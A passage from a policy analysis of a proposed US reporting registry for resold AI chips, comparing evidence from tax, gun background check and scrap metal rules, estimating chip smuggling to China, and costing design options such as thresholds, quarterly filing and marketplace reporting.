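These incentives depend on access to the registry, and many used servers no longer have a manufacturer's warranty to lose. A clean record has little value to a buyer who pays cash and plans to run the server until it breaks, or to a smuggler's customer in China.

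### Tax returns that someone else can contradict

Tax research gives some idea of how much a second source of information reduces evasion. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority chose at random for a thorough audit. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

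There is a similar gap in the United States. Taxpayers report wages with 99 per cent accuracy, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, while the misreporting rate is about 55 per cent for income with little or no outside reporting. Withholding accounts for part of the difference, since US employers deduct tax before paying staff, and a chip registry would have no equivalent.

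None of the three designs requires the buyer to file, so a chip seller's report would at first be more like a taxpayer's report of income that nobody else reports. The buyer's report of its next sale could contradict the seller, but perhaps not for years. Still, the tax figures probably overstate how tempted chip sellers would be, because skipping a serial-level report saves $54, while hiding $10,000 of income can save thousands of dollars in tax.

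### Background checks on private gun sales

US federal law requires licensed gun dealers to run background checks on buyers but exempts private sellers. Some states also require checks for private sales, which makes their laws a useful comparison for occasional chip sellers. The check resembles a verified report because the seller has to arrange it before handing over the gun.

Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared three such states with weighted averages of other states that had followed similar trends (*Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states*, 2018). They found that checks rose by 22 to 34 per cent in Delaware, depending on the type of gun. They found no overall increase in Washington or Colorado and suggested that people there might not be complying.

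A follow-up study covered handguns in Oregon and Washington until the end of 2018. *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) estimated an 18 per cent increase in checks in Oregon. That result is fairly weak, because two of the 27 comparison states had changes at least as large without a new law. Washington still showed no clear increase overall, though private sales grew from 1.3 per cent of its checks in the first year to 4.8 per cent in the last. Sellers there may have learned about the duty gradually.

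Surveys measure compliance more directly than the total number of background checks does, since licensed dealers account for most checks. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues cite a survey in which 57 per cent of private transfers went ahead without a check in states that didn't require one, compared with 26 per cent in states that did. The laws may have caused much of that difference, but gun owners in the states that passed them may already have been more careful.

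Ignorance of the law explains some of the remaining quarter. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* (Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues, 2021) found that in states requiring background checks for private sales, 60 per cent of gun owners correctly said that their state had this law, 29 per cent were unsure and 11 per cent thought it did not. Probably fewer than 60 per cent actually knew the law. In states without the requirement, 45 per cent of owners wrongly believed their state had one, so some of the correct answers were presumably guesses.

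Other sellers knew about the duty and objected to it. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* recounts that opponents of Washington's law held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital. Some sellers may not see checks as their job. The Journalist's Resource's *Can universal background checks curb gun violence?* cites a national survey in which 46 per cent of the 238 private gun sellers thought they were responsible for checking whether their buyers were eligible.

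Chip sellers would probably comply more often than private gun sellers. Most are organisations with accounts and invoices, and few would see a reporting duty as an attack on a constitutional right. A researcher who sells one card from a desktop computer is more like a private gun seller.

Suppose occasional sellers account for 10 per cent of used chips sold and fail to report a quarter of them, while regular dealers fail to report 2 per cent of theirs. About 4 per cent of used chips would then change hands unreported. The unreported share of sales would be higher, because occasional sellers tend to sell in small lots. The one-quarter figure comes from the gun survey and the other two are assumptions, so anything from 2 to 10 per cent would be plausible in the first few years.

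### Record-keeping by scrap metal dealers

The scrap metal trade offers better evidence on whether record-keeping can obstruct criminals. In January 2012, police in north-east England began Operation Tornado. Participating dealers asked anyone selling metal for cash for identification and kept copies for 12 months. The police had extended the scheme across England and Wales by September. A ban on cash payments followed in December, and the Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 then tightened licensing.

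*An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft* (Morgan, Hoare and Byron, 2015) used the staggered start to separate the effect of these measures from the effect of falling metal prices. Recorded thefts from electricity and telecommunications networks fell from about 47 a month in each region to 24. In the initial model, which adjusted for copper prices and other kinds of theft, the measures accounted for about 18 fewer thefts a month. The data covered only about 6 per cent of metal thefts, and the Home Office was evaluating a government policy, but the timing makes the result fairly convincing.

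*Prices, Policing and Policy* (Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues, 2018), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion by comparing regions that joined Operation Tornado early with those that joined late. Their summary for the UK Data Service's *Big Crime Rises, Big Crime Falls* puts the reduction in metal crime at more than 30 per cent within a few months. Neither study isolates the effect of record-keeping, because police enforcement increased at the same time.

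Kirchmaier and colleagues found that existing scrap metal dealers' turnover and profit margins fell significantly after the 2013 Act, compared with those of pawnshops and other waste firms. They attribute this to thieves having fewer places to sell stolen metal. But turnover would also fall if honest customers disliked the new rules or went to unlicensed dealers, and we can't tell from accounts alone which explanation is right. The Home Office's *To amend the law relating to dealers in scrap metal* (2014) estimated the net cost to business at £30.4 million a year, in 2009 prices.

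The improvement may not have lasted. The Home Office (2022) recommended keeping the Act, but the MSHC APPG, a British parliamentary group on metal and heritage crime, reports that thefts have risen sharply since 2019. The group found that no single body oversees the Act and concluded that the law isn't working.

The American evidence is weaker. Claims Journal (2017) reports that insurance claims for metal theft fell by 60 per cent between 2014 and 2016, which the insurers' crime bureau attributed to laws requiring records of sales. But claims also rise and fall with copper prices, and the bureau's figures don't separate the two causes. Colodny Fass' *Is Scrap Metal Theft Legislation Working for States?* describes the effect of state laws as unclear beyond anecdotes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that dealers who barely look at a seller's identification may undermine such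 laws.

Scrap laws require dealers to keep records, and thieves can hardly avoid dealers because stolen cable is worth little until one buys it. Chip smugglers need suppliers for their servers, so an honest supplier's report could expose them in a similar way. But the smugglers' customers are in China, where no US reporting duty would apply.

### Lawful ways to avoid a report

An owner who dislikes reporting can keep the server, but this makes little sense if it sits idle. At the financing cost and price decline assumed earlier, a $165,000 server loses about $163 a day. Within a working day, storage would cost more than a serial-level report, and after eight or nine days it would cost more than a verified report with a week's delay.

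The rent from a busy server may cover its power and space. An owner who was already undecided between selling it and running it for another year might keep it to avoid filing the report. Few cloud companies replacing H100s would be that undecided, because they need the rack space.

An owner could also avoid a transfer report by keeping the chips and renting out their computing power over the internet. But that requires customers, electricity and staff, which a university surplus office doesn't have available.

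Owners seem unlikely to scrap valuable chips to avoid reporting a sale. A single A100 module that sells for $2,500 brings in far more than the roughly $195 of staff time a verified report takes. The owner of an old but working card worth $150 might destroy it rather than check the buyer, but if the rule covered scrapping, the owner would still have to file a report.

A seller could avoid a reporting duty that covered only domestic sales by selling abroad, but would then have to comply with export controls. If freight and insurance cost an assumed $2,000, they alone would exceed the $1,350 cost of the verified report. Buyers and sellers who are both outside the duty's reach could avoid reporting more easily, by continuing to trade with each other.

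Trade in other goods seems to gather just outside the places where rules apply. The Journalist's Resource cites a study of 3,107 US counties, which found that gun shows cluster in counties next to states with universal background checks. Organisers may have chosen those places for other reasons, and the study covered only one year. Morgan and colleagues found that metal theft was rising in Scotland, which wasn't part of the English and Welsh measures against it, and suggested that some thieves had moved north.

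### How many chips do smugglers already move?

In their 2025 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They extrapolated from press investigations and online listings, and some of the listings were probably fake.

In 2023, the same two researchers thought there was an even chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was more than ten times as high. They estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent.

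Press reports from 2024 suggested that smuggled chips cost little more in China than lawful ones did in the United States. By 2026, Ferreira found sellers in China asking up to six times the US price for B300 servers. Stricter enforcement could explain the increase, but so could stronger demand for a new and scarce model. Given this change in the market, the number of chips smuggled each year may no longer be 140,000.

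The median falls within the earlier range of 65,000 to 750,000 used chips sold worldwide each year, but the two can't be compared directly because many smuggled chips were new. A $10,000 fine for missing paperwork would not discourage a smuggler who already risks prosecution and could sell a server for $2.7 million more than its US price.

### Do honest firms pay while smugglers carry on?

The obvious objection to a registry is that smugglers would ignore it while honest firms did the paperwork. Research on gun laws gives this some support. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) found no clear change in gun robberies or assaults in five states that extended checks to private sales. It notes that some buyers send another person to pass the check, while others steal guns or use the illegal market.

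*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) found lower gun homicide rates in states where buyers need a permit, but not in states that only require background checks at the sale. The study compares different states, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

Supporters of a registry can reply that it can expose smugglers who file nothing themselves. An honest dealer who sells to a smuggler reports the sale, much as an employer reports a worker's wages, and inspectors could then ask the buyer to show them the servers. Smugglers would therefore prefer to buy from people who don't report, including lawful sellers who have never heard of the requirement.

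Such inspections would be much less useful if many sales were missing from the record. Suppose 100,000 used chips are sold in a year, and smugglers obtain 2,000 of them through unreported sales. The table shows what inspectors would find if they looked for chips that weren't with their recorded owners.

| Lawful sales that go unreported | Lawfully sold chips with the wrong owner on record | Smuggled chips as a share of all mismatches |
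|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 | 67% |
| 4% | 3,920 | 34% |
| 26% | 25,480 | 7% |

At the 4 per cent rate estimated above, about one mismatch in three would be a smuggled chip, so mismatches would give investigators good leads. If the rate instead matched the one in the gun survey, inspectors would spend most of their time on universities and small dealers that had forgotten to file a form.

Even in a complete registry, a server that has secretly gone to China looks the same as one still running in its last recorded owner's data centre. To find out that it is missing, somebody has to visit the data centre, or find one of its chips elsewhere and look up the serial number. By then the recorded owner may have closed down, leaving investigators with only the dealer who sold to it to pursue.

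The reply is also stronger for sales abroad than for resale within the United States. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require notice of exports, reexports and ownership transfers so that it can track controlled chips outside the United States, where smugglers typically buy them. A reporting duty limited to American resale would miss most of those purchases but still require a broker in Texas to report selling a server to a university in Ohio.

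## Which design choices lower the cost, and what do they give up?

A legislature could make transfer reports much cheaper than under the serial-level design. Some changes only save typing, but others leave out information that investigators would want. The savings below are for a later year and, unless stated otherwise, are measured against the central cost of serial-level reports, which is $11,500 for the broker, $21,400 for the asset disposition firm, $1,600 for the cloud provider and $2,600 for the university. Several savings overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

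### Exempting small sales

The broker sells 7.5 chips at a time on average. Suppose 180 of its 200 sales are eight-chip servers and the other 20 are lots of three loose cards. Exempting sales of fewer than eight chips would save it only $840 a year, while exempting sales of fewer than 16 would free it from reporting. The university transfers four chips at a time, so it would be exempt under either threshold. The disposition firm and the cloud provider sell 30 and 50 chips at a time, so they would save nothing under either.

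At the higher threshold, the government would lose track of all 1,500 chips the broker sells each year. Smugglers don't need large lots. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the smuggling estimates above, describes shipments of anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

A threshold also gives sellers a reason to split lots. Splitting a 64-chip sale into eight sales of eight would avoid a serial-level report costing about $184. That saving wouldn't cover seven extra deliveries, but the seller could make a single delivery and write eight invoices for almost nothing. If reports had to be verified, splitting the sale could also avoid a week's delay and save about $7,000, which might well cover the extra deliveries.

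The rule could instead count everything a seller supplies to the same buyer over 12 months, much as the November rule adds up linked data centres. Sellers would then have to keep a running total of small sales to each buyer. A buyer could still get eight servers from eight different sellers without the government receiving any reports.

A threshold based on computing power would reflect the importance of a sale better than a chip count would. Eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly the same as 25 A100s. Few surplus offices would know how to calculate TPP, so the government would need to publish a list of models and their scores.

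### Exempting older models

Export rules already contain cut-offs that a registry could borrow. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main one as a TPP of 4,800. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, based on Nvidia's published speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a cut-off of 5,000 would exempt it from reporting but still cover the H100. Assuming A100s make up half of each firm's chips and half of its reports, the broker would save about $5,300 and the disposition firm $9,200.

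A registry could use the higher threshold in a January 2026 rule on exports to China. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), the rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Exempting everything below that threshold would save the four firms almost their whole cost, but the registry would miss nearly all of today's used market. BIS also set the threshold to decide which licence applications get a different review, and it still wants to know where those chips go.

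Exempting models by age would have a similar problem. An exemption that began six years after a model's launch would cover the A100 from 2026 and the H100 from 2028, just as Philpot expects far more used hardware to reach the market. Exempting even the A100 in 2026 may be too early, since the price of A100 servers on China's black market recently tripled.

### Filing less often

Sellers could send serial numbers and addresses once a quarter instead of after every sale. If this takes the two dealers four hours each per quarter, and the university and the cloud provider one hour each, it would save each dealer about $5,900 a year, the university $420 and the cloud provider $70.

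Quarterly filing would give the government the same information later. An average sale would be about six weeks old when the quarter ended, and by then a shell company of the kind Transformer describes could have relabeled the chips, shipped them to China and disappeared. Quarterly filing would also do little to lower the cost of verified reports, because most of that cost comes from checking buyers before delivery.

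Legislators could lower the cost further by requiring a report only when something seems wrong. A draft of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee takes this approach. Ordinary sales would then have almost no reporting cost, but officials would have no registry for tracing a smuggled chip.

### Pre-filled forms and bulk uploads

If the manufacturer gave the government a list of the chips it put into each server, a seller could enter one server number and the form would fill in the other details. The broker would save about $2,900 a year. The disposition firm would save $2,300 if it scraps chips singly, or up to $10,000 if the chips leave in their original servers. Pre-filling would do little for a university laboratory selling loose cards.

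Repairs would make these lists inaccurate. If 60 of every 2,000 chips were exchanged each year, the rate assumed for the cloud provider, about half of all eight-chip servers would contain at least one replacement after three years. Exempting warranty exchanges from reporting would save the provider $2,200 a year, but pre-filled forms would then contain more wrong serial numbers each year. A better rule would have the manufacturer report both the old and new chips' serial numbers, since it handles both chips.

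Bulk uploads would save dealers more. If stock software could send reports directly, each filing might take three minutes, BIS's estimate for an electronic export filing, instead of 30. Each dealer would save $6,300 a year, and the disposition firm another $2,600 because nobody would have to copy the serial numbers of working chips. The provider would save about $600. If connecting the software cost $2,000 (assumed), the dealers would recover the money within four months, but the provider would need more than three years. Connecting it probably isn't worthwhile for the university's ten varied transfers.

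With both changes, the broker's later-year cost would fall from $11,500 to about $2,300, and the government would receive the same information. The main risk is a software error repeated in every report, such as counting an eight-chip board as one chip.

Software could improve the broker's reports. Grunewald explains in Transformer that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. If the server still runs, a broker who never sees it could ask the seller for a signed list of its chips instead of trusting typed numbers.

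### One report per shipment

If each shipment needed only one report, reporting the earlier example of a chain of sales through two brokers would cost $54 instead of $162. Assuming this eliminated a tenth of the broker's reports, the broker would save about $1,100 a year. The other three firms would save little or nothing because they mostly take possession of their chips.

The report would leave out intermediaries, which smugglers often use. A shared shipment number would avoid this. Each broker would enter its own purchase and sale under that number without seeing anyone else's entry, and the government could avoid counting the same chips twice. However, this would eliminate most of the saving.

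### Relying on the buyer's statement

Sellers may spend too long on buyer checks if they can't tell how much checking is enough. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave chip factories "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky transactions. A similar rule for resellers might require a signed ownership statement, a search of the restricted-party lists and a look at the company register. A seller who did all this, and ignored no warning signs, would face no penalty if the buyer had lied.

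If that cut the check on a new buyer from 2¼ hours to 15 minutes, the broker would save $14,000 of the $41,300 it pays for verified reports in a later year. If buyers also signed immediately, so that checks no longer delayed or prevented any sales, the broker would save about $25,300 and the disposition firm $88,200 of its $115,000. No other choice saves as much, although the larger savings depend on buyers having their paperwork ready.

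A shell company would sign a false statement, but random checks would restore some of the deterrent. BIS has accepted sampling elsewhere. Laboratories testing chips for export to China may examine a representative sample from a batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If officials checked one buyer's statement in 20, a smuggler making ten purchases would have a 40 per cent chance of facing at least one check, though it might come after the chips were gone.

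### Making online marketplaces report

A marketplace knows the buyer, the seller and often the delivery address, so it could file on the seller's behalf. If half of each firm's sales went through a marketplace, the broker would save $3,500 a year in filing time and the disposition firm $2,600. Higher marketplace fees would offset some of those savings.

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, already makes US marketplaces check their sellers. Congress wanted to make online transactions more transparent, according to the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law alongside the states. The duties depend on a seller's volume:

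- A seller becomes "high-volume" after 200 separate sales of new or unused consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, in any 12 months of the past 24.
- The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details, and ten more to verify them. JD Supra's *FTC Publishes INFORM Act Guidance* adds that it must keep them current, so sellers should expect requests at least once a year.
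- Once a seller's revenue on the site reaches $20,000, the marketplace must generally disclose some of the information.

Used AI chips fall outside the Act because they are neither new nor household goods. Its thresholds would also suit them badly. The disposition firm sells $67.5 million of hardware a year but makes only 150 sales, so it would not meet the sales threshold. The broker makes 200 sales, but according to the National Law Review, each marketplace counts only the sales made through it, so the broker could avoid the duty by splitting its sales between two sites. A threshold based on the number of chips or their value would work better.

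The Act also requires checks on sellers, whereas export officials mainly worry about buyers. A marketplace could verify each buyer once for all its sellers. A buyer with five new suppliers would then need one $158 check instead of five, saving $630. But buyers who wanted to avoid the check could go back to private deals.

There is little evidence on how well marketplaces comply with the INFORM Consumers Act. *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case* covers the FTC's action against the shopping site Temu, and McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC settles INFORM Act case over online marketplace violations* reports a settlement. We can't tell from enforcement against one very large site whether small ones comply. The Act applies to marketplaces with as few as one outside seller, so many may never have heard of it.

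### What the government would need

BIS staff would have to read the reports, answer questions and follow up on mismatches. The Congressional Budget Office expects that BIS would need ten more employees under the Chip Security Act, at $240,000 each a year (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Those employees' work would include processing licences and finding unlicensed exporters, so the estimate isn't for a resale registry.

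Suppose a registry official works 1,800 hours a year at that salary cost and spends ten minutes on each report. Using the upper estimates given earlier, the registry would need roughly two officials, costing $0.5 million a year, to handle 24,000 transfers of large lots, or 18 officials, costing $4.2 million, to handle 190,000 transfers of single servers. If each report took an hour because officials reviewed the buyer's ownership, it would need 13 officials for large lots, costing $3.2 million, or 106 for single servers, costing $25 million.

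Pre-filled forms and bulk uploads would also need new computer systems. One bill would authorise $25 million a year for four years to modernise BIS's technology, including data sharing with outsiders (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act*, 2026). A registry would presumably need only part of that modernisation, but it might have to wait for the rest. Another bill would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts, at about $390,000 each a year according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails*.

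Hiring fewer officials could cost more than it saves if sellers had to wait for approval. On the earlier assumptions about financing and falling prices, a one-day wait on every sale would cost the disposition firm about $67,000 a year, the broker's clients $22,000, the cloud provider $7,400 and the university $240. For a 64-chip sale worth $960,000, each day costs about $950, so shortening the wait by one day on roughly 250 such sales would cover the $240,000 cost of an official. Instant automatic receipts would avoid the wait, but BIS would lose the chance to stop a bad sale before delivery.

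The budget office also considered firms that need no licence but help to produce, sell or transfer advanced chips. The bill would make them supply information when the Commerce Department asked for it. The office expected them to have it readily available and put the cost below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a closer look. That limit is very loose, since 190,000 serial-level reports at $54 each would cost about $10 million before fixed costs. Even the same number of verified reports, each with a week's delay, would cost about $200 million at the model's price of $15,000 a chip, still under the limit.

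### What industry and advocates are asking for

Most lobbying has been about the Chip Security Act's location checks on exported chips. The act's supporters hope to attach it to this year's defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the Senate Banking chair backed a group of chip bills on 3 December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) opposes "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association argues that they would be complex and costly, and could make foreign customers trust American chips less. However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives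 had privately agreed the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in June to support the bill. They predicted more sales, larger deals and faster export approvals because buyers and officials would be more confident (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). The bill would also expand the market for these companies' own services.

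The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the industry's objections, describes a software check that locates a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal, without revealing what the chip computes. Companies would keep the data and tell the government only about credible signs of diversion or tampering. Sites without internet access could use audits or certifications instead. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and the servers that send the signals $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also warns that smugglers might fake the signals and that firms would have to pay for audits and staff as well.

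The technical objection does not apply to resale reports, because listing serial numbers requires no new chip feature. The cost objection still applies, but different organizations would bear the cost. A university might have only 40 chips over which to spread its reporting cost, whereas Nvidia could spread the cost of a software update over millions. Foreign customers' trust matters much less for a sale from Texas to Ohio, though a buyer abroad might object to having its name and address in a US database.

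The faster approvals that tracking companies promise would help only sellers who need approval, and domestic resellers currently don't. The advocates' privacy argument counts against a registry, because a registry would give the government information about every ordinary sale. Tracking technology could still support a registry by checking whether a chip remains near its recorded address.

Supporters and sceptics of location checks both have reason to want a better-funded BIS. FDD Action (2026), which supports the checks, argues that the agency can't keep up with the current scale of smuggling. CSIS is more sceptical of mandatory checks and wants stronger enforcement first, along with voluntary verification that gives trusted firms easier terms. Applied to resale, this could let dealers with audited records file quarterly while others report each sale, but the government would then depend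 partly on private auditors.

### Savings and losses compared

The table gives later-year savings to the nearest $100, based on the assumptions above. The good-faith row shows savings relative to verified reports, and its higher figures assume that checks no longer delay or stop any sales.

| Design choice | Broker | Disposition firm | Cloud provider | University | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
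| Exempt sales under 8 chips | $800 | – | – | $2,600 | Small lots and loose cards |
| Exempt sales under 16 chips | $11,500 | – | – | $2,600 | Sales of single servers; more reason to split lots |
| Exempt the A100 | $5,300 | $9,200 | $300 | $500 | A model that smugglers still want |
| File quarterly | $5,900 | $5,900 | $100 | $400 | Prompt warning of a suspicious sale |
| Report only suspected diversion | $10,500 | $18,400 | $600 | $1,600 | The registry of ordinary sales |
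| Pre-fill serial numbers | $2,900 | $2,300–10,000 | $300 | Up to $200 | Accuracy, if nobody reports repairs |
| Bulk upload | $6,300 | $8,900 | $600 | Little | Nothing, unless software repeats an error |
| One report per shipment | $1,100 | – | – | – | Names of intermediaries |
| Marketplace files for half of sales | $3,500 | $2,600 | $200 | $100 | Some sales, if buyers move to private deals |
| Good-faith protection | $14,000–25,300 | $10,500–88,200 | $700–11,100 | $700–1,100 | Some false statements that a longer check would catch |
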